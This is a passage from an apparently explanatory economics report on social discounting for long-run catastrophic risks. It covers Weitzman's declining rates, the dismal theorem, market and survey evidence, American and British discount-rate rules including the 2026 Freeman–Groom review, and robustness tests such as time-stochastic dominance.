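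Declining rates have influenced official rules in Britain, France and elsewhere, but the published schedules look more precise than the evidence allows. To compute a schedule, an analyst must know the probability of every possible rate. *How certain are we about the certainty-equivalent long term social discount rate?* (Freeman and Groom, 2016) examines what happens if experts agree on only some features of that probability distribution.

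One thought experiment starts from a survey in which Weitzman asked economists for the right discount rate for climate projects and received 2,160 answers. A government convenes a panel to decide how much weight each answer deserves. The panel agrees that the rate lies between 0% and 19.11% and that its mean is 4.03%. One member could still put all the weight on 4.03%, while another could put 79% on zero and 21% on 19.11%. For a benefit in 100 years, the first member would use a discount rate of 4% and the second would use 0.2%.

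The gap narrows as agreement extends beyond the mean. The table adds the standard deviation, then the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is), then the kurtosis (how heavy its tails are), to cover the first four moments. The last column gives the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from one more ton of emissions, measured here per ton of carbon.

| What the panel agrees on | Value today of $1 million in 100 years | Value today of $1 million in 400 years | Social cost of carbon |
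|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $18,000 to $789,000 | $0.10 to $789,000 | $5 to $189 |
| Mean and standard deviation | $30,000 to $346,000 | $0.92 to $344,000 | $7 to $84 |
| First three moments | $63,000 to $262,000 | $31 to $258,000 | $11 to $64 |
| First four moments | $83,000 to $189,000 | $159 to $176,000 | $14 to $46 |

With four moments fixed, the possible rates stay fairly close together for about 75 years. They then spread out, to between 1.7% and 2.5% at 100 years, and the present values diverge far more. As in Weitzman's proof, this happens because two distributions can share all four moments even though one puts a 17.6% weight on a rate of zero and the other puts none on any rate below 2%. Over 400 years, the 17.6% weight on a zero rate accounts for almost all of the present value at the top of the range, which is $176,000.

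One eccentric opinion can dominate the long-run discount rate. The lowest answer in Weitzman's survey was −3%, from a single respondent. If every answer gets equal weight, that answer makes the certainty-equivalent rate negative beyond about 250 years, and $1 million due in 400 years has a present value of $76.8 million.

These bounds are widest when they are based on economists' opinions. When Freeman and Groom apply the same method to a model in which trend growth is either 1% or 3%, agreement on four moments puts the social cost of carbon between $13.60 and $16.50, which is precise enough for most purposes. But agreement on only three moments widens the range to between $12.90 and $27.30, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish the fourth moment, kurtosis, for growth over the next four centuries. The problem is minor for ordinary infrastructure. The benefits of the first phase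 of HS2, a British railway appraised over 75 years, range only from £22 billion to £25 billion, even when based on the opinion survey.

### Benefits that arrive in bad times

Everything so far assumes that the future benefit is the same whether the economy flourishes or stagnates. Weitzman states this assumption, but it rarely holds for measures against catastrophe. People buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout, because the money comes when they have lost their house. A public project whose benefits come in bad times is likewise worth more than its average benefit.

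To account for this, an analyst can give each possible state of the world its own benefit B and its own discount rate r:

**PV = E[B·e^(−rt)]**

By the Ramsey rule, the rate is low in states where people stay poor and high in states where they grow rich. (Stress discounting, a method for appraising nuclear waste, uses just two such scenarios.) The expression splits into two parts:

**PV = E[B]·E[e^(−rt)] + Cov(B, e^(−rt))**

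The first part is the average benefit multiplied by the average discount factor, as in Weitzman's calculation. The second is the covariance, which is positive if the benefit tends to be large in the states where a future dollar is worth most. The table shows three projects, each with an average benefit of $100 billion in 100 years, when the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%.

| Benefit in 100 years | Average benefit × average factor | Covariance | Present value |
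|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in either state | $18.5 billion | 0 | $18.5 billion |
| $200 billion in the poor state (1%) only | $18.5 billion | +$18.4 billion | $37 billion |
| $200 billion in the rich state (7%) only | $18.5 billion | −$18.4 billion | $0.1 billion |

The extreme rates exaggerate the gap between the last two projects, but the direction of the effect is general, and it matters for risky technologies as well as for protection against them. Suppose a technology will bring $1 trillion in the rich state and cost $100 billion in the poor one. Its average payoff is $450 billion, which is worth $83 billion today at the average discount factor. When each state is discounted at its own rate, the gain adds $0.6 billion to the technology's expected present value and the loss subtracts $18.5 billion, leaving a net loss of about $18 billion.

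Financial economists usually put this adjustment into the discount rate. They add βφ to the safe rate, where β measures how strongly the project's benefit rises with consumption and φ is the premium for bearing the economy's own risk. A project with a negative β works like insurance, so its discount rate should be below the safe rate. With past volatility of 3% and η = 2, φ is only 0.18%, so the adjustment hardly matters. Allowing for rare disasters of the kind Barro studied raises φ to between 3% and 5%, which is enough to reverse the conclusions of many cost-benefit analyses.

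Governments have often ignored β because of a 1970 theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, under which the public can spread a project's risk so widely that it disappears. The theorem applies only to risks unrelated to the wider economy, and Gollier and Hammitt call applying it to public projects in general a logical mistake. In a survey by Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2023), economic experts recommended a separate rate for each project, although they penalised risky public projects much less than financial markets penalise private ones.

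Even the sign of β can be disputed. If the main uncertainty about climate change is how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, cutting emissions brings the greatest benefits in futures where warming has made people poorer, so β is negative. Nordhaus found the opposite in simulations with his RICE climate model. In the model, fast growth raises both incomes and emissions, so the worst warming tends to occur in wealthy futures. A negative β is harder to dispute for a disaster large enough to shrink the whole economy, because the disaster itself makes people poorer, and help is most valuable when people are poor.

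### The dismal theorem

In 2009 Weitzman took this last point to its extreme. Under certain assumptions, his "dismal theorem" implies that people today should give up almost anything to guarantee future generations a tiny amount of consumption. With δ set to zero, the argument runs as follows.

1. One guaranteed unit of consumption at date t is worth E[(C_t/C_0)^(−η)] units today, which is expected marginal utility relative to the present.
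2. Write y for the logarithm of C_t/C_0. The value becomes E[e^(−ηy)], which grows exponentially as y falls and has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.
3. If y follows a bell curve with a known spread, the average is finite, because the probability of an extreme fall shrinks faster than e^(−ηy) grows.
4. But nobody knows the true spread. Averaging over bell curves with different spreads, with no limit on how wide they can be, can produce a Student-t distribution. It has fat tails, in which the probability of a fall of size |y| shrinks only as a power of |y|.
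5. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value is infinite.

The example below compares a thin tail with a fat tail, using η = 2. Both start from a 1-in-1,000 chance that consumption drops to a tenth of today's level or less. In the thin tail, the chance of deeper drops shrinks as it does in a bell curve. In the fat tail, the starting chance is divided by the cube of the number of tenfold falls.

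| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance, thin tail | Value × chance | Chance, fat tail | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | $100 | 1 in 1,000 | $0.10 | 1 in 1,000 | $0.10 |
| 1/100 | $10,000 | 1 in a trillion | under $0.01 | 1 in 8,000 | $1.25 |
| 1/1,000 | $1 million | 1 in 10²⁷ | under $0.01 | 1 in 27,000 | $37 |
| 1/10,000 | $100 million | 1 in 10⁴⁸ | under $0.01 | 1 in 64,000 | $1,563 |

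An analyst can ignore everything below the first row if the tail is thin, but if it is fat, each row adds more to the total than all the rows above it combined, and the total has no limit.

Weitzman had climate change in mind. Estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide have ranged from about 1.5°C to 4.5°C for more than four decades, as Lewandowsky and colleagues note, and there are physical reasons to doubt that research will narrow the range much. But the same mathematics would justify unlimited spending against any danger with a fat tail, and a society that faced two such dangers could not spend without limit on both.

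### Putting a limit on the loss

Several economists rejected the infinite result, among them Horowitz and Lange in 2009 and Nordhaus in 2011. Gollier and Hammitt report two of the critics' main objections, that marginal utility probably has an upper limit and that arbitrarily volatile growth is unrealistic. Either limit would make the result finite. If an extra dollar can never be worth more than a million times what it is worth today, its expected value can't exceed that either. If volatility is limited, the tail of the growth distribution eventually thins out like a bell curve's.

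Robert Pindyck raises a more basic problem, which Freeman and Groom read as the claim that nobody knows the probability distributions that long-term discounting requires. This weakens the theorem, which depends on the exact shape of the tail where there are no observations. It equally weakens any calculation that assumes a thin tail and concludes that the extremes can be ignored.

The infinite value in the theorem also has limited implications for policy, because it applies only to the first tiny guaranteed amount. Once people in the worst future have something to live on, the next dollar is worth much less to them. Suppose there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that people in that future would otherwise have nothing, that η is 2, and that each dollar set aside today provides one dollar then. The first cent has unlimited value, but the best amount to set aside is only about 0.3% of today's consumption.

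The value of a statistical life (VSL) gives another reason to put a limit on the loss. People accept a small extra risk of death when they take a dangerous job for higher pay, which they would not do if death were infinitely bad. At a VSL of $10 million, the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive would be a finite loss of $80,000 trillion. Before discounting, a 1-in-10,000 chance of that loss has an expected cost of $8 trillion, and a 1-in-a-million chance has one of $80 billion.

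A cap removes the infinity, but extreme outcomes can still dominate the estimate. In the fat-tailed example, raising the cap on the value of an extra dollar from $10,000 to $1 million makes the contribution of the extreme tail about thirty times larger. A single expected loss then mostly reflects the analyst's choice of cap and guess about the tail. Weitzman later drew the modest lesson that fat tails should "make economists less confident" about cost-benefit analysis of climate change, as quoted in Pannell Discussions' *Weitzman discounting* (2019).

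Even if the harm in any one year is capped, the total depends on how long the harm lasts. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, Weitzman shows that expected harm can also grow without limit when δ is uncertain and might be almost zero. A permanent yearly loss of wellbeing adds up to about 1/δ times the yearly loss, and this total grows without limit as δ approaches zero. A known minimum extinction hazard would prevent this, because δ could not fall below it.

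## Rates found in markets, expert surveys and government rules

Testing a decision at several discount rates requires choosing a lowest and a highest rate. The Ramsey rule alone gives little help, because defensible values of δ, η and g produce rates from about zero to 6%. Evidence from market lending rates, expert recommendations and government rules narrows this range considerably. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from mixing rates for safe payoffs with rates for risky ones.

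### Bonds and shares

Jordà and colleagues (2019) compiled investment returns in 16 countries from 1870 to 2015. Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2022) cite the averages in *The Discounting Premium Puzzle*. Government bills earned 0.98% a year after inflation, and shares earned 6.89%. A $1 trillion loss in 100 years has a present value of $377 billion at the rate on bills and $1.3 billion at the rate on shares.

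Most of the gap is compensation for risk, so a rate near 7% suits a project whose benefits rise and fall with company profits, but not one that protects against a disaster.

The 0.98% has a different weakness, which is that it measures what an investor would have earned by repeatedly buying short-term bills. Nobody ever agreed to it as the rate for a century-long loan. Inflation-linked bonds are more useful because they fix a return for decades. Freeman and Groom give the British yields for June 2026 as 1.7% over 10 years, 2.2% over 20 and 30 years, and 2.0% over 40. These yields can also mislead, since they stayed well below the Treasury's own safe rate for years, partly because central banks were buying bonds.

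### Leases that outlast their buyers

Housing provides some of the only market evidence on discount rates over more than a century. In Britain and Singapore, some buyers own a home permanently (a freehold), while others own it for a fixed term (a leasehold), after which it returns to the landowner. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel, 2015) compared the prices of freeholds with those of leaseholds lasting 99 to 999 years, adjusting for differences between the homes.

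The price gap is what buyers will pay today for the use of a home after the lease runs out. If rents grow at a constant rate k and buyers discount them at r, a lease with T years left should be cheaper than the freehold by the fraction

**e^(−(r − k)T)**

Giglio and colleagues found that 100-year leases sold for at least 10% less than similar freeholds, and they put the discount rate for rents more than 100 years away below 2.6%. If rents grow by 0.7% a year, a 100-year lease should cost about 15% less than a freehold when buyers discount at 2.6%, but only 1.4% less at 5% and about 0.2% less at 7%.

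Leases with more than 700 years left sold for about as much as freeholds, though they carry many of the same nuisances as shorter leases. This suggests that the price gap for shorter leases doesn't come mainly from buyers' dislike of things like ground rents and landlords' rules. If it did, the gap would make the discount rate look too low. Rents are also risky. If they tend to fall when the economy does badly, part of the 2.6% is payment for risk, and the rate for a safe benefit should be lower still.

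The price difference between leaseholds and freeholds cannot show how people weigh harm to strangers, because someone who pays more for a freehold may be thinking of their heirs, or only of the resale price.

### Do interest rates reveal expectations about AI?

Market rates may also reflect what investors expect from AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlin argued in 2023, and later in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, that long-term rates would rise if investors expected AI either to make them much richer or to cause human extinction, because both expectations give people less reason to save. They support this with data from many countries showing that real interest rates tend to be higher when expected growth is higher. They concluded that investors as a whole did not expect either outcome within about 30 years.

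How much this shows depends on the probability in question. Suppose δ is zero apart from any extinction risk, η is 1 and annual growth is normally 2%, so that the safe 30-year rate is 2%. The table shows how the rate changes if investors see some chance that annual growth will jump to 10% after the first decade, or that humanity will go extinct within 30 years.

| Chance of the event | 30-year rate, growth boom | 30-year rate, extinction |
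|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 6.2% | 9.7% |

A yield of 2.2% would be unlikely if investors were nearly sure of either event. But it is compatible with a 10% chance of extinction, which would add only about a third of a percentage point to the yield, less than yields often move for other reasons. Low interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect AI to change everything soon, but almost no evidence that they consider the danger negligible. A risk of 10%, or even 1%, would dominate most cost-benefit calculations.

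Critics also doubt that bond prices would reflect such beliefs even if well-informed people held them. A trader who expects extinction can profit from rising rates only if other investors come to share that expectation beforehand. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would lower rates. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or saw less chance of an extreme outcome. But the study covers few releases, so other economic news in the same weeks could account for part of the fall.

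If market rates did include a large allowance for the risk of extinction from AI, they would be the wrong rates for judging whether to deploy it, because the analysis would count the danger twice, once as a harm and again as a reason to give later harms less weight.

### What experts recommend

The best-known attempt to ask economists directly what discount rate to use is Weitzman's 2001 survey, which drew 2,160 answers. The mean was 3.96% and the standard deviation 2.94 percentage points. Weitzman asked what rate to apply to the benefits of slowing climate change, and did not separate the discount for delay from the discount for risk. Gollier and colleagues suggest another complication, because climate modelers usually assume that damage grows with the economy. Correcting for that growth might lower Weitzman's average to about 2%.

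Drupp and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 200 economists who had written on discounting and asked them for the long-run discount rate on safe benefits. The median answer was 2%, the mean was 2.25% and the standard deviation was 1.63 percentage points. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. Over 90% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%, but not necessarily every rate in that range, so this group could include one economist who would accept only 1% and another who would accept only 3%.

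The surveys look further apart than they are at long delays. Weitzman treated the spread of answers as uncertainty about the true rate and described it by a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that rules out negative rates. If μ is the mean answer and s the standard deviation, the rate for one further year of delay at date t is

**R(t) = μ / (1 + ts²/μ)**

The formula gives an average rate of 2.1% over a century when applied to his own results, and 1.5% when applied to the 2018 figures. A trillion-dollar loss a century from now then has a present value of $122 billion or $226 billion, less than a twofold difference. Discounting at the two mean rates would instead give $19 billion or $105 billion. Part of the spread is moral disagreement, however, and averaging moral views is harder to justify than averaging forecasts.

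Frikk Nesje and colleagues (2023) surveyed philosophers for *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* and found that they, like economists, recommended rates of around 2%, even though many philosophers reject time preference and so might be expected to recommend much lower rates. The two groups' reasons differ, which matters for catastrophes because some of those reasons apply to money but not to deaths.

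Gollier and colleagues asked a broader group whether the discount rate should depend on a project's risk. In early 2021 they emailed 5,392 highly ranked economists from all fields. Of the 948 who answered the opening question, 76% said it should. Those who agreed then gave rates for several kinds of benefit, most of which would arrive in 10 years.

| What the rate applies to | Mean recommended rate | Standard deviation |
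|---|---|---|
| Climate damage | 2.28% | 2.22 points |
| A certain benefit | 2.30% | 1.72 points |
| Health projects | 2.79% | 1.90 points |
| Railways | 3.38% | 2.06 points |

Respondents give railways the highest rate, as theory suggests they should, because people travel and ship more in a boom, but the differences are small. The study estimates from US data that when national income rises by 1%, the output of railways rises by 2.27% and that of hospitals falls by 0.32%. With rounded versions of these figures and a modest 2% premium for economy-wide risk, the rate for railways should be 4.6 percentage points higher than the rate for health, but the respondents' averages differ by only 0.6 points.

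The economists who preferred one rate for all projects recommended an average of 2.53% for benefits in 10 years and 2.26% for benefits in 100 years. They may have rejected financial markets' attitude to risk, or they may not have thought much about it. On average, they rated their familiarity with social discounting at about 4 out of 10. Only 663 people finished the questionnaire, and they did so during the pandemic, when the value of a hospital in bad times was unusually obvious.

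### The American rules

In Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US agencies how to assess new regulations. The 2003 version requires them to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. According to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, the 3% rate is officially the rate at which society trades present for future consumption, and the 7% rate is the average pre-tax return on private capital.

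A loss in 100 years has a present value about 45 times as large at a 3% discount rate as at 7%. Gollier calls 7% "incredibly high" for a rate after inflation, and it is very close to the historical return on shares. US guidance has also accepted that rates as low as 1% might be justified in some cases, according to Cordes (2026) in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

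*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, by Xie, records that OMB proposed replacing the two rates with a default of 1.7% in April 2023 and raised it to 2.0% in the final text that November. A comment on the American Economic Association's website defended the change as an update of the data using almost the same method. The 3% rate had been based on the return on safe savings, and one common measure of that return had been below 3% in every quarter since 2003.

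Cordes, one of OMB's eight peer reviewers, agreed that 7% was too high but objected to the draft's 1.7%. He thought the decimal place implied more precision than anyone had, and pointed out that loose monetary policy had kept Treasury yields artificially low. He preferred a default of about 3%, with alternatives of 2% and of 4% or 5%. The British yields of June 2026 seem to partly support both Cordes and the draft. Safe rates have risen now that bond purchases affect them less, but only to about 2%.

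The revised Circular A-4 applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 but to most final ones only from January 2025, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). Later that month, President Trump ordered OMB, in Executive Order 14192, to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 text. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also withdrew the revised companion guidance on federal programmes and restored the 1992 version.

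The American rates were again 3% and 7% in 2026. OMB (2026) issued new figures that March for decisions such as whether to lease or buy, but stated that they do not apply to regulations or public investment. The government also uses 7% to track the costs that agencies impose and remove under Executive Order 14192. For example, OIRA, the office that reviews regulations, enters a $200 million cost that begins in 2025 as $187 million in 2024 terms (*Accounting Methods under EO 14192*).

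OIRA argues that the rate favours neither side of this account because costs and savings can come in any order, whereas in the analysis of a single regulation, benefits never arrive much before costs. When a dangerous technology is permitted, the benefits come before the costs, so a 7% rate clearly favours approval.

### The British rules

According to HM Treasury, the discount rate in force before the 2026 review was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Since 2018, officials have also left out costs and benefits that fall after 125 years. For a hazard that lasts thousands of years, this cut-off matters more than any of the rates, because a loss in year 126 gets no weight.

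The review by Freeman and Groom, dated 30 June 2026, rebuilt the calculation. They cut expected growth from 2%, which was the average for 1949 to 1999, to 1.5%. They raised η from 1 to 1.25, left δ at 0.5%, and took off half a point for the chance of rare economic disasters:

**0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%**

They compared this figure with bond yields, their own survey and other countries' guidelines, and settled on a rate of 2% for safe benefits. They added one percentage point for ordinary projects, whose benefits tend to be smaller when the economy does badly. The extra point replaces the Treasury's old allowance for catastrophic risk. It is a compromise between their welfare model, which could justify about half a point, and market evidence, which pointed to 1.9 points.

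For projects such as pandemic preparedness, which protect society in very bad times, Freeman and Groom instead subtract half a percentage point from the safe rate.

| British schedule | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Present value of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | $51 billion |
| Recommended, ordinary projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | $78 billion |
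| Recommended, protective projects | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | $339 billion |

For a distant catastrophe, the choice between the last two rows matters far more than the cut in the headline rate. Freeman and Groom propose the lower schedule for measures that reduce a danger, but the same reasoning applies to a technology that adds to one. If a government used the lower schedule only for the first, it could value preventing a disaster at $339 billion but count causing an identical one as a loss of $78 billion.

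For effects beyond 125 years, they would abandon standard rates and have officials model people's welfare directly. They also want officials to stop testing results at other discount rates, because they think a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that affect later generations, officials would instead list the undiscounted gains and losses year by year, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately. A single rate makes it easier to compare two railway schemes, but it is harder to defend for a risk a century away, given Freeman and Groom's own warning about errors in estimating the rate.

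On 4 September the Treasury announced the cut in the headline rate to 3%, Preetika Parashuraman reported for Reuters. EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) dates the department's formal response to 28 October.

### Countries that adjust for risk

France goes further than Britain and sets a rate for each project according to its β, or how strongly its benefits rise with incomes. Gollier and colleagues give the formula as

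**r = 1.2% + 2% × β**

With the American estimates of β, a hospital would get a rate of about 0.6% and a railway about 5.7%. The Netherlands makes a rougher distinction, normally using 2.25%, but 1.6% for costs that hardly depend on usage and 2.9% for benefits that depend heavily on usage and the state of the economy. Earlier this century, Norway had a system similar to the French one, but it went back to a single rate.

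In practice, β has to be estimated for every project. Freeman and Groom report that officials abroad have been slow to use such schedules, even in departments that would have gained from a lower rate. A technology that has not yet been deployed has no record from which to estimate β. For its worst outcomes, however, knowing that β is negative may be enough, because the loss itself would make people poorer.

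### A range for testing decisions

Most of this evidence supports a discount rate between 1% and 3% for a safe gain or loss a century away. Long bond yields, the rates from the leases and the experts' usual answers all fall in this range, as does the recommended British schedule averaged over 100 years. Weitzman's survey also gives a rate in this range after allowing for the spread of its answers. If a decision changes depending on which rate in this range is used, informed people could reasonably decide either way.

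There are also good reasons to look outside it. Rates between zero and 1% are appropriate for losses that would occur when people are poor, and for deaths if δ is close to zero. Analysts who write for American agencies must still report results at 7%. But that test was designed for ordinary investments, so if a project looks safe only at 7%, the result is little help in judging whether the catastrophe is worth risking.

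| Source | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Government bills, 1870–2015 | 0.98% | Return on repeated short, safe loans |
| Shares, 1870–2015 | 6.89% | Return on risky investment |
| British inflation-linked bonds, June 2026 | 1.7% to 2.2% | Safe return over 10 to 40 years |
| British and Singaporean leases | Below 2.6% | Discount on rents over 100 years away |
| Weitzman's survey, 2001 | Mean 3.96% | Economists' rate for climate benefits |
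| Drupp and colleagues, 2018 | Median 2%; over 90% accept a rate within 1% to 3% | Discounting experts' long-run safe rate |
| Nesje and colleagues, 2023 | About 2% | Philosophers' recommended rate |
| Gollier and colleagues, 2021 survey | Means of 2.28% to 3.38% | Economists' rates for different public projects |
| United States, 2026 | 3% and 7% | Regulations |
| Britain, recommended by Freeman and Groom | 3% falling to 2.25%; 1.5% falling to 0.75% | Ordinary projects; protective projects |
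| France | 1.2% plus 2% × β | Public projects, adjusted for risk |
| Netherlands | 1.6% to 2.9% | Public projects, by type of cost or benefit |

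## Tests that require a decision to hold across a range of rates

People who can't agree on one discount rate may still agree on a range, such as the 1% to 3% that most evidence supports for a safe gain or loss a century away. A robustness test checks whether a decision stays the same at every rate in the range. If it does, they can make the decision without agreeing on a single rate.

### Finding where the verdict changes

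A hypothetical project brings benefits of $10 billion a year for 30 years, starting a year from now, and causes an expected loss of $2 trillion in year 100. The loss could be a 1-in-50 chance of a $100 trillion disaster. The last column of the table adds an upfront cost of $100 billion. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Discount rate | Present value of benefits | Present value of loss | NPV | NPV with upfront cost |
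|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 258 | 739 | −481 | −581 |
| 2% | 224 | 276 | −52 | −152 |
| 3% | 196 | 104 | +92 | −8 |
| 5% | 154 | 15 | +139 | +39 |
| 7% | 124 | 2 | +122 | +22 |
| 10% | 94 | 0.1 | +94 | −6 |

Without the upfront cost, the project fails at 1% and 2% and passes at 3% and above. Its switching rate, at which the NPV is zero, is about 2.25%. An American agency that tested the project at the official rates of 3% and 7% would find that it passes at both and might call it robust, although it fails across more than half of the range from 1% to 3%.

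The switching rate also depends on the size and probability of the loss. Halving the expected loss lowers the switching rate to about 1.4%, and doubling the expected loss raises it to about 3.1%. In this example, misjudging the probability of disaster by a factor of two matters about as much as misjudging the discount rate by 0.8 percentage points.

With the upfront cost, the project has two switching rates, at about 3.1% and 9.3%, and passes only between them. An analyst who tested only 3% and 10% would see the project fail at both and might wrongly conclude that it fails at every rate in between.

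Testing at only two rates can just as easily lead to approving a policy that fails at a rate between them. Banning the project gives up its benefits and avoids its costs, so the NPV of a ban is the project's NPV with the sign reversed. The ban passes at both 3% and 10%, but at 5% it would cost society $39 billion.

The number of switching rates can't exceed the number of times the yearly cash flow changes sign. The first version of the project has gains followed by a loss, which is one change, so it can have at most one switching rate. The second version has a cost, then gains, then a loss, so it can have up to two. Many dangerous technologies follow this second pattern because they are expensive to build. For them, an analyst should calculate the NPV at closely spaced rates across the whole range, not only at its ends.

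### Cumulating the cash flows

Switching rates only cover constant discount rates, but several governments use declining ones. Time dominance covers every schedule of discount rates at once. Øyvind Bøhren and Terje Hansen developed it in 1980, and Steinar Ekern extended it in 1981. *Is there space for agreement on climate change?* (Dietz and Matei, 2013) gives a short account of it.

The analyst adds up each project's undiscounted cash flows year by year. If project A's running total is never below project B's, and is above it at least once, A has first-order time dominance over B. Everyone who prefers a dollar sooner to a dollar later should then choose A, whatever their discount rate.

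To see why, let x_t be the difference between the two projects' cash flows in year t, X(t) the running total of those differences, and v_t the present value of a dollar received in year t. If the last cash flow comes in year T, rearranging the usual sum gives

**NPV = v_T X(T) + Σ (v_t − v_{t+1}) X(t)**

where the sum runs from year 0 to year T − 1. Since v_t is positive and falls every year, each running total has a positive weight. If no running total is negative, the NPV can't be negative either.

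Second-order dominance also assumes that v_t falls by less each year, as it does at any constant positive rate. Suppose choosing A instead of B brings $10 billion now, costs $15 billion next year and brings another $10 billion the year after. The running totals are 10, −5 and 5, so first-order dominance fails. The running totals of those totals are 10, 5 and 10. A has second-order dominance because these are all positive and the first set of totals also ends above zero. Someone could prefer B only if their v_t fell by more in the second year than in the first.

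The first-order test gives no verdict on the invented project. Without the upfront cost, the project's running total reaches $300 billion in year 30, stays there until year 99 and falls to −$1.7 trillion in year 100. Neither the project nor doing nothing dominates the other, because the project is ahead for 99 years but ends far below zero. The second-order test gives no verdict either. The project would dominate only if the expected loss were $300 billion or less, in which case it would pass a cost-benefit test even with no discounting.

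Dietz and Matei point out that a project that costs more at the start than the alternative can't dominate it at any order, however large its later benefits. Bøhren and Hansen suggested scaling cash flows to the size of the investment, which helps to compare two investments but not to decide whether to invest at all.

Time dominance is demanding because a project must pass at every positive discount rate, including rates close to zero. An analyst can make the test more useful by discounting the cash flows at the lowest rate anyone considers defensible before adding them up year by year. If the running total never falls below zero, the project passes under every schedule whose yearly rates are at or above that minimum.

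At 2.25%, the invented project's running total rises to about $216 billion and ends just above zero. The discount rate in the schedule that Freeman and Groom recommend for ordinary British projects never falls below 2.25%, so the project also passes under that schedule, with an NPV of about $40 billion.

### Adding risk

Time dominance treats the cash flows as certain. Stochastic dominance, an older method, compares risky options without specifying how much people dislike risk, but it leaves out time. *Spaces for agreement* (Dietz and Matei, 2015) combines the two into time-stochastic dominance, a method for finding decisions that everyone in a broad class would make, even if they disagree about both time and risk.

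They define the classes by two functions. The discount function v gives the weight on wellbeing at each date, so it reflects δ rather than the discount rate for money. The utility function u gives the wellbeing people get from each level of consumption.

| Class | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| V₁ | Anyone who gives later wellbeing less weight |
| V₂ | Members of V₁ whose weights fall more and more slowly |
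| U₁ | Anyone who never prefers less consumption to more |
| U₂ | Members of U₁ who don't seek out risk |

The broadest group combines V₁ and U₁, and covers impatient people with any attitude to risk. Dietz and Matei's first proposition gives the exact condition for all of them to prefer option X to option Y. Let F_s(z) be the chance that X pays z or less in year s, and G_s(z) the same chance for Y. With yearly payoffs, the condition is

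**Σ [G_s(z) − F_s(z)] ≥ 0 for every payoff z and every date t**

where the sum covers all years up to t, and at least one of these sums must be above zero. In other words, however low someone sets the bar and whenever they stop counting, Y must have had at least as much chance as X of falling short.

For example, suppose that X pays 3 or 5 in the first year and 1 or 5 in the second, while Y pays 1 or 5 in the first year and 2 or 5 in the second. In each case, the two payoffs are equally likely. The table adds up the chances of getting each payoff or less.

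| Payoff or less | X, first year | Y, first year | X, both years | Y, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

X dominates Y because X's figure is never higher than Y's. X's worst outcome in the second year is lower than Y's worst outcome that year, but Y has an outcome just as low a year earlier.

A technology can never pass an exact dominance test if its worst outcome is worse than anything that could happen without it. Such a technology creates some chance that consumption will fall to a level it could never otherwise reach, and no amount of earlier benefit can offset that. Excluding people who seek out risk doesn't help, because the dominance condition fails at the bottom of the distribution. But the test can't reject the technology either, since it makes people better off in the early years.

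### Ignoring extreme preferences

Strict dominance can fail because of a preference that almost nobody has. Dietz and Matei borrow an example from Moshe Levy, in which one gamble pays $1 million with a 99% chance and 50 cents otherwise, while the alternative is a certain dollar. Nearly everyone would take the gamble, but it doesn't dominate, because someone might care only about having at least a dollar.

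In 2002, Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed a way around this called almost stochastic dominance. An analyst plots the two cumulative distributions, measures the area between them, and calculates ε, the share of that area where the dominance condition fails. Anyone whose highest value for an extra dollar is at most 1/ε − 1 times their lowest will still prefer the favoured option. In the gamble, ε is about 5 in a billion, so someone would have to value some dollars about 200 million times as much as others to turn it down.

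Dietz and Matei extend the idea to time and apply it to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. They ran the model 1,000 times with different values for eight uncertain inputs, including productivity growth, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and the damage from warming. They compared business as usual with five policies that cap atmospheric carbon dioxide at levels from 450 to 650 parts per million (ppm).

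None of the five policies passed the test of exact dominance, even when the test was limited to people who don't seek out risk. The policies cost money in the early decades, before they have much effect on the climate. In futures where productivity grows very slowly, their costs also exceed their benefits, because emissions are low anyway and people are already poor.

The violations were small, however. The last column of the table is 1/γ − 1, where γ is the share in the second column. It is the limit on how much people's preferences may vary, as explained below.

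| Carbon dioxide limit | Violation, any attitude to risk | Violation, no risk-seeking | Permitted variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 ppm | 0.009% | 0.002% | 11,000-fold |
| 600 ppm | 0.045% | 0.045% | 2,200-fold |
| 550 ppm | 0.092% | 0.231% | 1,100-fold |
| 500 ppm | 0.188% | 0.605% | 530-fold |
| 450 ppm | 0.388% | 1.363% | 260-fold |

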